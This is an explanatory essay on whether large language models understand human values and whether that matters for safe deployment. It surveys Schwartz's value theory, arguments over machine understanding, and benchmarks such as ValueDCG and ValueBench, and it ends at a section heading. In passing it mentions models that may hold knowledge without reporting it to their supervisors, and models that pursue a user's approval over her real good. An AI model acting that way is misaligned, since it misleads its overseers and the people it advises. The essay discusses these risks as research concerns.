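# Do large language models understand human values, and does it matter for safe deployment?

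## What is meant by human values, understanding and safe deployment

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Products built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions, draft legal letters and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. One argument for letting them do so is that the underlying models understand human values and are therefore safe to use. People act on similar arguments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose models from the AI company Anthropic to give access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that its training method made them "value-aligned". According to the paper, nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

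The argument sounds like a single step, but it contains at least six, and a later one can fail while the earlier ones hold. Take a woman who asks a model whether she should seek legal control over the affairs of her 82-year-old father, who refuses to leave his house. For understanding to deliver safety here, the model has to:

1. Recognise the values at stake. The father's wish to decide for himself pulls against his safety.
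2. Explain them, including what would change the verdict (he keeps leaving the gas on, say).
3. Respond to the right reasons. The advice should shift if his memory is failing and stay put if only his name changes.
4. Know whose values apply. Families and legal systems differ on how much say grown children have.
5. Hold those values as goals, so that the system is really working towards the father's good and not, for instance, towards his daughter's approval.
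6. Act on them, also when she pushes back or the case resembles nothing in the training data.

Value understanding covers recognising values, explaining them and telling which considerations bear on them. Researchers have begun to test these abilities separately. The ValueDCG benchmark scores recognition apart from explanation, and "moral competence" means getting moral answers right because of the morally relevant considerations. Value understanding does not include holding values or following them, so a confidence trickster can understand his victim's values very well.

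### Human values

The account of values most popular with AI researchers comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that reach across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten of them from what people need as organisms, what they need in order to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive:

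- Self-direction: thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring.
- Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge.
- Hedonism: pleasure for oneself.
- Achievement: personal success through competence, as one's society measures it.
- Power: status, and control over people and resources.
- Security: safety and stability, for society, relationships and oneself.
- Conformity: holding back impulses that would upset others or break social expectations.
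- Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion.
- Benevolence: the welfare of the people one deals with regularly.
- Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, so that universalism, at the end of the list, sits next to self-direction at the start. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and an act that serves one tends to serve the other. For example, seeking success usually goes well with seeking status. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence. The father who will not leave his house is an example of self-direction conflicting with security. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at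 different times.

On this theory, people in all cultures recognise the ten values but rank them differently. A value orientation is the relative importance that a person, group or model gives to different values. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) represents it as a vector. A measurement takes a set of values V and data D on what somebody says and does, and returns weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), where wᵢ is the relative importance of the i-th value. In the paper's example, people discuss a plan for a new park. Those who care most about hedonism talk about recreation, and those who care most about economic efficiency talk about the cost. A model may estimate somebody else's weights correctly while its own answers reflect quite different ones.

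The evidence for the circle is broad. Schwartz found the same pattern of oppositions in samples from 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) extends the support to 82 countries. Individuals differ widely in how they rank the values, but the average ranking is similar in most groups. When researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey had missed, no eleventh value emerged. The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Ye and colleagues used a language model to extract value-laden statements from 791 blogs and recovered the circle roughly, with a few values out of place. They then compared their scores with those of an older method that counts value-related words. For the same broad group of values, the two methods correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. They describe these correlations as theoretically expected though not strong, but correlations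 this small leave it open whether the two methods measure the same thing.

Work on language models also often uses the World Values Survey and Moral Foundations Theory. The survey is an international project that has asked national samples about family, religion, work and politics in repeated waves since 1981. Researchers can compare a model's answers with what these populations report. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, traces moral judgement to intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its questionnaires measure how much weight a respondent puts on each. The theory is narrower than Schwartz's, since it leaves out goals such as pleasure and success that people value without thinking them moral. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) use both theories in *VALUEFLOW* and add lists of duties and rights,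 on the ground that no single scheme covers everything people mean by values.

### Preferences, norms and moral truths

A preference is a ranking of the available options, and a value is part of the reason for that ranking. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives the example of a diner who wants a restaurant that is open and that allows the intimacy she values in being with others. Only the second criterion expresses a value. The difference matters because one preference can come from several values. The daughter may prefer a care home because she fears for her father or because she would like to stop worrying, and we can't tell which from her choice alone.

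*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of values, and that turning them into a single utility score neglects the possibility that some values have no common scale. The case for preferences is mostly practical, because a rater can choose between two answers in seconds without any theory of value.

Norms are more specific than values. "Obtain consent before surgery" is a norm about one kind of act. One of the values behind it is self-direction, which also supports norms about other kinds of acts.

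Human values are distinct from moral truths, if there are any. Schwartz's list describes what people care about, and it includes power, but that does not make domination good. A model can describe human values accurately without settling which ones people ought to have. Definitions in AI research do not always separate the two. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) takes aligning AI with human values to mean that systems do "what people morally ought to do, as defined by individuals or society", which combines what people ought to do with what they happen to endorse.

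Many papers on value alignment don't define values. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback or preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two readers scored each paper. Of the 94, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't mention which group's values the system should follow. Yet 90% treated values as measurable.

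The exact percentages are uncertain. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Starting from papers on human feedback also tilts the sample towards preferences, because those methods train on preferences. But even if the true share of papers without a definition were 60%, the claim that "the model is aligned with human values" would still have no fixed meaning in most of this literature.

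### How a language model learns about values

A language model gets its knowledge mainly from pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the model, which at each point assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text, by minimising −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The text includes advice columns, court rulings, scripture and many arguments, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about what people value and how they argue about it.

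How a large language model behaves depends mainly on post-training. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Some also use a model to criticise and grade answers against a written list of principles, a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that tuning on examples and ratings changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it should not be pictured as a removable filter over a neutral core. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting text equally well whether an honest person or a liar would write it. Only post-training favours honest answers, and only to the extent that the examples, raters and principles distinguish them from dishonest ones.

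### What "understanding" can mean

People use the word "understanding" in at least three senses. One is reliable behaviour, which Lin calls functional understanding. This is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and anyone can test for it without examining the model's internals. Another is internal representation, meaning that some state inside the model stands for a concept and helps produce the answer. The most demanding is understanding in the human sense, which involves connecting words to experience. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) illustrates this sense with tickling. Understanding a tickle means linking the word to a sensation, whereas a language model can only link it to other words.

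Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the classic argument that language models do not understand. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model cannot learn the relation from text alone, however much it is given.

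In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, a highly intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns to predict their replies. It can keep up small talk. But when one of them sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can offer only stock praise because it has no idea what a coconut is, and when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help. Applied to values, the worry is that a model has been trained on millions of sentences containing the word "suffering" without ever encountering anything that suffers.

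Experiments gave this view some support. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were clues to many of the correct answers. When they removed those clues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing, as Mitchell and Krakauer recount.

The octopus argument, however, covers only systems trained purely to predict strings, while current assistants have also learned from human ratings and often from images. Its practical prediction also looks weaker now. In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A current assistant gives usable advice. A sceptic can reply that the training text contains a lot about bears, and *Language writ large* suggests that constraints inherent in human language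 at scale may explain some of the coherence of models that have no senses.

The best evidence on the other side comes from studies of the models' internal workings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguishes three tiers: forming concepts, linking concepts into facts about the world, and finding principles that unify many facts. For the first tier, it cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest activations occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature drives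 the model's output as well as correlating with the topic.

"Grokking" is offered as evidence that models can grasp principles. In grokking, a network that has only memorised its training examples abruptly begins to solve new ones, typically while its internal complexity falls. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only tally word sequences, but it does not yet show that a model has an internal feature for fairness, or that such a feature governs its advice. A feature for fairness is harder to establish than one for a concrete object such as a bridge.

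When Mitchell and Krakauer wrote, researchers were evenly split on whether language models could understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle do so in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a review of the field, treats the question as still open. Lin accepts that the models have rich internal representations but denies that they have human-like understanding. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the deadlock to people projecting human traits onto machines, and proposes that models build their own form of understanding from text.

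Work on safety can proceed without resolving this dispute. Whether the father wrongly loses control of his affairs depends on what the system does, regardless of what it experiences, if anything. Even humanlike understanding would not guarantee safety, since people who understand suffering still cause it. Reliable behaviour is therefore the sense of "understanding" that matters most for safe deployment.

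A model's internal representations are evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. BERT, for example, passed its test until someone changed the wording. If a model's good answers about consent come from a representation of consent rather than a verbal cue, it is more likely to answer well in an unfamiliar case. However, Beckmann and Queloz point out that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in the same model, so finding a sophisticated mechanism does not guarantee that it will handle the next question. A model can also represent a value well without having it as a goal.

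### Safe deployment

Safe deployment means that the risk from a stated use is acceptable. Risk here is roughly the expected harm, Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each kind of harm and sᵢ is its severity. On this definition, no model is safe in general, just as no drug is safe at every dose for every patient. Someone also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to whom, which is a value judgement.

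A definition of safe deployment has to include how the model is used, as the difference between a chatbot and an agent shows. A chatbot returns text to a person. In an agent, software carries out some of the model's output as commands, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back so the model can choose the next action. Lin notes that the same pretrained model can be used in either system, and that the surrounding software changes what it can do. On a genomics benchmark, a model with access to online databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

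If a chatbot gives the daughter bad advice about her father, she can reconsider or ask a lawyer before acting. An agent with access to her email, her bank and the court's filing system could file the petition and move his money before anyone had checked its work. If both systems misjudge one case in a thousand, mistakes are equally likely, but the agent's are more severe, and its later steps may build on them. A spending limit, or a rule that a person must approve every filing, would reduce that risk without changing what the model understands.

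## Naming a value in a text and explaining it

A model may name the right value for a text without being able to say why it applies, or explain a value fluently after failing to notice it. Zhang and colleagues argue that understanding a value requires both recognizing it ("know what") and explaining it ("know why"), and their benchmark, *ValueDCG*, tests both abilities. They consider such understanding essential for safety because language models already influence people's decisions.

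Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a model writes answers, how well it tells good answers from bad ones, and how well it describes an answer's flaws. Saunders and colleagues were worried that a model could detect a flaw without reporting it to the people who supervise it. Their measurements suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as criticism. Zhang and colleagues leave out the writing of answers and apply the other two measures to values. DCG stands for "discriminator-critique gap", the difference between how well a model recognises values and how well it explains them.

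### How ValueDCG works

The benchmark starts from texts that people have already labelled. Some come from ETHICS, a 2021 dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues that contains short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Others come from ValueNet, which pairs each short description of everyday behaviour with one of Schwartz's ten values and records whether the behaviour supports the value, opposes it or is unrelated to it. Zhang and colleagues used 13 values, with up to 500 texts for each.

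Take an invented item, "I cancelled my holiday to look after my sister's children", with benevolence as the value. The test then runs as follows:

1. The model says whether the text expresses benevolence, opposes it or leaves it untouched. The answer is correct if it matches the dataset's label.
2. The model explains the label in three ways. For attribution, it says why the text expresses benevolence (the speaker gave up something she wanted for people close to her). For the counterfactual, it says what would reverse the label, such as leaving the children alone to catch the flight. For the rebuttal, it argues against a rival reading, perhaps that benevolence doesn't come into it because she only wanted to avoid a family row.
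3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grades these explanations from 1 to 5.
4. The final score is the absolute difference between recognition and explanation.

In symbols, for a value v with N texts:

Rᵥ = (100/N) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Gᵥ = |Rᵥ − Eᵥ|

yᵢ is the label of the i-th text, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, so Rᵥ is the percentage of correct answers. Eᵥ is the model's average explanation grade, rescaled to a maximum of 100. A small gap Gᵥ counts as good understanding.

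Zhang and colleagues tested four models from Meta: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (weights), and Llama-3 with 8 billion. Ten human annotators checked 200 items. The argument about size rests on the Llama-2 models, because they belong to one generation and differ mainly in size. The table below gives their averages over the 13 values. The figures come from ValueDCG, except for the column "explanation minus recognition", which is calculated from them by subtraction.

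| Model | Recognition | Explanation | Explanation minus recognition | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 45.3 | 67.2 | 21.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 45.0 | 69.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 51.5 | 71.8 | 20.3 | 26.0 |

The 70B model's average explanation score is 71.8 and its average recognition score is 51.5, a difference of 20.3 points. The benchmark instead averages the absolute gap for each value, which gives 26.0. The two figures differ because the model recognised some values better than it explained them. For example, if explanation leads by 30 points on one value and trails by 10 on another, the average difference is 10 with the signs and 20 without them. For the 13B model the two figures are almost the same, so its explanation score was higher on practically every value.

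### Does understanding fall as models grow?

The average gap rises with model size, from 23.4 to 24.9 to 26.0. *ValueDCG* concludes from this that larger models understand human values less well. It also suggests that models may be using context to write plausible explanations without understanding the underlying value.

The table does not support the claim about size. Recognition rose by 6.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, and explanation rose by 4.6. The 70B model is therefore better at both abilities that are supposed to make up understanding. It comes out worse only because the benchmark measures the gap between the two scores.

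The gap between a model's recognition and explanation scores is a poor measure of either ability. A model that scores 20 on both has a gap of zero, the best possible result, while one that scores 95 on recognition and 75 on explanation has a gap of 20. The second model would still be the better choice to advise the daughter in the earlier example.

Dropping the sign also gives the same score to two failures that need different remedies. Saunders and colleagues were worried about models that have knowledge they don't express, whereas the Llama-2 models mostly show the opposite pattern, explaining labels better than they find them. Dropping the sign also makes a model score worse when its recognition improves so much that it overtakes its explanation, which is part of what happened to the 70B model. If we keep the signs, its difference of 20.3 is the smallest of the three.

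Subtracting one score from the other may also not be valid. The recognition score is a percentage of correct answers, while the explanation score is another model's judgment of an essay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are not comparable within a model. The choice of conversion alone can move the result by several points. For example, a grade of 3.5 out of 5 becomes 70 if we multiply by 20, but 62.5 if we set the lowest grade to zero.

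The rising trend also depends on a single value. Without Security, the average gaps become about 23.5, 24.7 and 23.5, and the trend disappears. (Zhang and colleagues don't report this recalculation.) The averages with and without Security imply that the biggest model's gap on that value is 13 × 26.0 − 12 × 23.5 = 56 points, compared with about 22 for the 7B model and 27 for the 13B model. Such a large gap on one value out of 13 in one model is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that understanding declines with size.

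Some of the recognition scores are below one in three, which is worse than random guessing among three equally common labels. A model can score this low if it keeps choosing one label whatever the text, or if it misreads the format of the question, and neither is much evidence of whether it understands the value. Most labels in ETHICS record whether conduct is acceptable or a reason is a good one, so accuracy on ETHICS measures moral judgement as much as value recognition.

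The most serious flaw for the present question is that the explanation test gives the model the correct label and asks for an explanation of it. A model that has just said the holiday text has nothing to do with benevolence can therefore still earn a high grade for explaining why it does. This tests whether a model can defend someone else's verdict, which is a useful skill but isn't the same as having reasons for its own. The suspicion about plausible explanations is also partly a result of this design, because we should expect a fluent writer to do better at explaining a value it has been given than at recognizing one.

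A more informative score would count the texts that a model both labels correctly and explains soundly. The separate averages don't determine this number. A model that recognises the value in 50% of texts and gives sound explanations for 70% might do both on anywhere from 20% to 50% of them.

The result still supports a modest conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, open models of this kind were much better at writing a decent explanation of a value label they were given than at finding the label in a text. Anyone who judged such a model by how well it explained values would have overestimated how often it identified them.

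The benchmark's history is another reason to be cautious about the effect of model size. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Zhang and colleagues took their values from the Schwartz Value Survey, had GPT-4 produce a set of dialogues about them, and compared five models with GPT-4's answers. Recognition improved strongly with size, while explanation was high throughout. On those results, the gap should shrink as models grow, the opposite of the later finding. The data, the models and the standard of correctness all changed between versions, so we can't say which change reversed the result, but a real effect of size ought to have been more consistent. The 2025 NeurIPS workshop version has a new title and presents the method as a "practical implementation framework", but it still covers four models and concludes that understanding declines with size.

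### Relations between values

Recognising values requires knowing how they relate to each other as well as labelling them in a text. For example, authority is a form of power, and individualism conflicts with collectivism. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested this knowledge in *ValueBench*, using 44 established psychology questionnaires that cover 453 traits and values. Many of the questionnaires have a published structure that groups narrow values under broad ones. Ren, Ye and colleagues also criticised the first version of ValueDCG for relying on "heuristically generated ground truth". The questionnaires gave them a standard that psychologists had set independently of any language model.

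In the main test, the model receives two values with their definitions. It restates the definitions, explains how the values are related, names the relationship, and decides whether the values are relevant to each other. Two values count as relevant if one is part of the other, or if they are synonyms or opposites. Ren and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true relationships that a model finds with the share of its claimed relationships that are true.

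GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the six models, reached an F1 of 85.7 when asked only whether either of two values could be a part of the other. Its score dropped to 65.7 when it had to identify which was part of which. Sometimes a model explained that B was a part of A and then, in the same response, answered that A was a part of B. A test that graded the explanation and the answer separately would have missed this contradiction.

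Ren and colleagues tested two of the Llama-2 models that Zhang and colleagues used. On the easier prompt, F1 rose from 47.0 for the 7B model to 70.0 for the 70B model, but on the harder prompt it fell slightly, from 59.1 to 55.9. The larger model therefore did much better or slightly worse than the smaller one, depending on how the question was worded.

They also gave the models single questionnaire statements and asked which values lay behind them. The six models performed similarly. The first value they named was correct for 66% to 70% of statements, and at least one of the first three was correct for 79% to 85%. The marking was lenient. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models under test, marked the answers and accepted any that were relevant to the official value. Opposites counted as relevant, so a model could in principle get credit for answering "collectivism" when the statement was about individualism.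 The statements were also short and direct, whereas people asking for advice seldom state their values so plainly.

In a last task, the models wrote arguments for or against a given value. GPT-4 Turbo rated the arguments between 8.6 and 9.4 out of 10 for fitting the value, but only between 4.2 and 5.5 for adding anything beyond the definition the model had received. This fits the reading of ValueDCG above. The models of that time could write arguments that were relevant to a value, but the arguments added little to its definition.

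### How well newer models recognise values

Developers have since replaced every model tested in ValueDCG and ValueBench, so those results are now mainly of historical interest. The most detailed recent test is in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* by Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026). They gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked for the three values that each text most clearly expressed, in order. For example, self-direction is the right answer for a text about how people have to study and gain knowledge on their own. The prompt named the values but did not define them.

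Chetvergov and colleagues left one model out of the main analysis because it often failed to return a usable answer. The other 20 put the right value first 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and included it among their three answers 89.2% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, put the right value first 85.9% of the time. Three more models scored between 78% and 81%, including one with about half as many parameters as its nearest rival.

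The best model's 85.9% is higher than the human result. Two annotators from a group of twelve independently labelled each text, and their individual choices matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, although they had definitions and examples to consult and the models did not. But the reference labels came from language models, so the higher score doesn't show that the best model recognises values better than people do. Chetvergov and colleagues had a specialised model and GPT-4.1-mini label a large pool of texts, kept only the texts on which the two agreed, and from those took the ones with the highest scores. Texts chosen this way are likely to be easy for another language model to label.

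That selection also makes the test easier than labelling ordinary language. The two models agreed on 14,516 of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, or about a third. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4.1-mini could answer that no value was present, which it did for 12% to 31% of texts, depending on the value the other model had chosen. Even so, the 68.3% accuracy was measured on clear examples, and it would almost certainly be lower on random messages.

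Human disagreement limits how high any score can meaningfully go. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. When they disagreed, both readings were often defensible. A man who locks up his late mother's house every night may care about security or tradition, and quite possibly both. When Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the 611 texts on which both people had confirmed the reference label, the models' average accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 70.6%, so doubtful labels can't explain most of the models' errors.

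### Which values models confuse

Whether a 30% error rate matters depends on which errors the model makes. Mixing up stimulation and hedonism may hardly change its advice, while mixing up security and power could change it a great deal.

Chetvergov and colleagues looked for pairs of values that models confuse more often than their overall error patterns would predict. A model that overuses the label "benevolence" will make many mistakes involving benevolence even if it has no special difficulty telling it apart from a neighbouring value. To account for this, they reshuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times, keeping fixed the number of errors on each value and the number of times the model wrongly used each label. They then checked which confusions were more common in the real data than in the reshuffled data.

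In about half of the errors (50.9%), the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% after reshuffling. This is mildly reassuring, since neighbouring values rest on similar motives. The right value was among the model's other two answers in 87.5% of these cases, but in only 47.2% of the errors where it chose a more distant value.

Eight confusions recurred across models, and several of them run mainly in one direction:

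- Models read universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts. The reverse happened in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. In practice, a demand that everyone should have equal access to something turns into a story about kindness.
- They read conformity as security in 16.5% of cases, against 1.9% the other way. The model replaces following a rule with the safety that the rule produces.
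- They read tradition as conformity in 13.7% of cases, against 2.3% the other way, so that keeping up an inherited practice becomes mere obedience.
- They read security as power over four times as often as the reshuffled data would predict, typically by taking protective control for domination.

The last of these applies directly to the father who won't leave his house. His daughter wants legal control over his affairs because she is afraid for him. A model with this confusion would misread her motive as a wish to be in charge, and it could advise her on that basis even if it could define both values perfectly when asked.

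Universalism was the hardest value for the models to identify overall. They found it in only 47.5% of the texts that expressed it, but were right 83.3% of the time when they named it. They seem to use the label only for obvious cases. Testing only whether they use it correctly would therefore overstate how well they recognize universalism.

The models varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model specialised for programming, mistook universalism for benevolence in 80% of cases, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the recurring mistakes comparatively rarely. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so anyone deploying a model can learn little about it by testing another from the same developer.

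Errors of this kind also don't cancel out in aggregate. Over half of the models' errors (55.5%) crossed the boundaries between Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Pooled over all models, the errors overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation, the group that contains security, conformity and tradition, by 3.0 points. If a city used a model with these errors to sort thousands of letters from residents by the values they express, it would conclude that its residents care more about novelty and independence than they do.

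### Longer texts, and texts with no value in them

Every text in the Russian test expresses some value, and the model must pick one. In ordinary writing, a reader must also notice when no value is present. Yeste and Rosso (2026) studied this harder task in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, using news articles and political manifestos. Their refined list of 19 Schwartz values separates, for example, personal from societal security. About half of the sentences in their data express no value, and around 6% express more than one.

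Researchers compared three general-purpose language models, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, with much smaller models that they had trained on nearly 45,000 labelled sentences. They tested every model with the sentence alone, with its neighbouring sentences, and with the whole document. Showing the whole document improved the small trained models by 2.5 to 3.8 points of macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the values, so that rare values count as much as common ones), but it didn't consistently help the large ones. This is surprising if one thinks of understanding as using context to interpret a remark, although a full article also contains a lot of material unrelated to the sentence.

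Explanations of the values themselves helped more reliably. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes with definitions, guidance for annotators and contrasts between similar values, and attached the two closest notes to each text. This improved every type of model. When they attached random notes instead, the small trained models still benefited, apparently from seeing any description of the values, but the large language models did not.

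That control suggests that the large models were using the content of the notes. They had a rough idea of each value, and a sentence distinguishing it from similar values made that idea more precise. For example, the notes distinguish caring for people close to you from concern for everyone, and the models in the Russian study failed most often on this distinction. Those models had seen only the names of the values, so some of their errors may reflect unfamiliarity with the definitions rather than an inability to understand what a text is about. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that definitions or examples in the prompt might have changed the pattern.

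Yeste and Rosso found that larger models aren't always better at recognizing values. They compared only one model at each size, and the models came from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. But their finding agrees with the results for Llama-2 on ValueBench and with the Russian study, where a 14-billion-parameter model almost matched one of 27 billion. These results give us reason not to assume that a larger model will fix the errors of the present one, though they don't support the claim that understanding declines as models grow.

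These results also don't cover the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Chetvergov and colleagues name mostly open models of moderate size, and the three large models in Yeste and Rosso's comparison date from 2024 and 2025. The newer systems may well do better, but that is an extrapolation from their performance on other tasks.

### Models as judges of values

Researchers often use one language model to identify the values expressed in another's advice. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini first lists the Schwartz values present in a text, and GPT-4.1 then labels each one as endorsed, discouraged or discussed neutrally. On 240 examples, the models' labels matched those of human annotators with a kappa of about 0.62, compared with 0.75 between two people deciding whether a value was present.

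A kappa of 0.62 is good enough for comparing large groups of texts, where errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but much less adequate for judging a single piece of advice. Systematic errors distort the group comparisons too. If the judge tends to label demands for fairness as kindness, every model's texts will appear to express slightly more kindness and slightly less concern for equality than they do.

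Explanations of values are harder to judge than labels, and the newer studies have mostly not assessed them. Chetvergov and colleagues asked each model for a reason of up to 25 words, but they used the reasons to work out why models made mistakes and did not grade them. Yeste and Rosso asked only for labels. There is therefore much less evidence on whether models can explain values than on whether they can name them, even though fluent explanations impress chatbot users most.

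One test of explanations that depends less on a judge's taste is to ask the model for its own label, without supplying the right one, and for a change to the text that would reverse that label. The tester then makes the change and gives the model the new text in a fresh conversation. If its answer was that leaving the children alone would turn an act of benevolence into the opposite, it should label the new text as the opposite of benevolence. If it doesn't, its explanation plays no part in how it labels the text, even if GPT-4o would have graded that explanation highly.

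## Whether a model's moral answers depend on the right reasons

Researchers can also test a model's moral verdicts by changing the text and seeing how the answer changes. Suppose a model advises the daughter not to seek control of her father's affairs. That may be good advice, but she got it by luck if the model would have advised the opposite had she listed her options in a different order.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. Competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Joshua May,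 a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" are assuming an ability nobody has tests for. He doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Three difficulties in testing for competence

The facsimile problem is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Language models have read the questions researchers devised for people and experts' comments on them, so a thoughtful answer to a well-known dilemma may come from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests, which use new questions designed to make imitation fail. One of their questions involves an artificial insemination that alters the usual relations between father, son and brother. A model that relies on superficial features of the story might condemn it as incest, although it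 involves no sex between relatives. Another adversarial method is to ask the same question in several formats. In one case the paper cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short answer.

Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations can bear on one case, and that their weight depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Confirmatory tests are designed to find positive evidence that a model can tell morally relevant details from irrelevant ones. The tester substitutes both kinds of detail into the same question and checks which ones change the model's answer.

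Moral pluralism means that standards differ between cultures and between areas of life, so there is often no single answer key. According to UAB Reporter, the paper suggests a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests. Pluralism also complicates the other tests, because whether a detail is relevant can depend on the culture. The day of the week is irrelevant to most moral questions, but it matters if a daughter wants her observant Jewish father to sign papers on a Saturday.

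### A worked example of a substitution test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A daughter moves £2,000 from her father's savings to pay for a carer, and he has agreed to it. The model says that this is acceptable, which we take to be right. The tester then writes 40 variants, each with one change:

- Twenty variants change a relevant fact, so that the verdict ought to become "unacceptable". In some of them the father has refused (consent), and in others the payment leaves him unable to heat his house (harm).
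- Twenty variants change something irrelevant, so that the verdict ought to stay the same. She makes the transfer on a Thursday, or the options carry the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B.

Model A changes its verdict in 18 of the 20 relevant variants and 6 of the 20 irrelevant ones. The table compares it with a second model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes after a relevant substitution (ideal: 20) | 18 | 12 |
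| Verdict changes after an irrelevant substitution (ideal: 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts out of 40 | 18 + 14 = 32 | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Both models are 80% accurate, but they make different errors. Model A changes its verdict in response to nearly every relevant fact, but 6 of its 24 changes have no good reason. Model B never changes its verdict because of the weekday, but in eight cases it fails to change it when the father has refused or will come to harm. Subtracting the rate of changes for irrelevant facts from the rate for relevant ones would also hide this difference, because the result is 60 points for both models. Asking the question in several forms and taking the majority answer may help with Model A, but Model B would probably fail to account for the refusal each time.

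A real test should include unchanged repetitions of the original question, because models often answer the same prompt differently. If the verdict also changes in 6 of 20 repetitions, the weekday isn't causing the changes. Twenty variants are very few, since with 6 changes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. And a model could pass by reacting to the word "refused", so some variants should convey the refusal indirectly, for instance by having the father leave the room whenever she raises the subject.

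People may also disagree about which details are relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds vivid descriptions of suffering to its scenarios, such as "terrified screams", while keeping the physical consequences the same. Some people might consider the screams irrelevant because the harm has not changed, while others might see them as evidence of how bad the harm is.

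### How wording and format move moral answers

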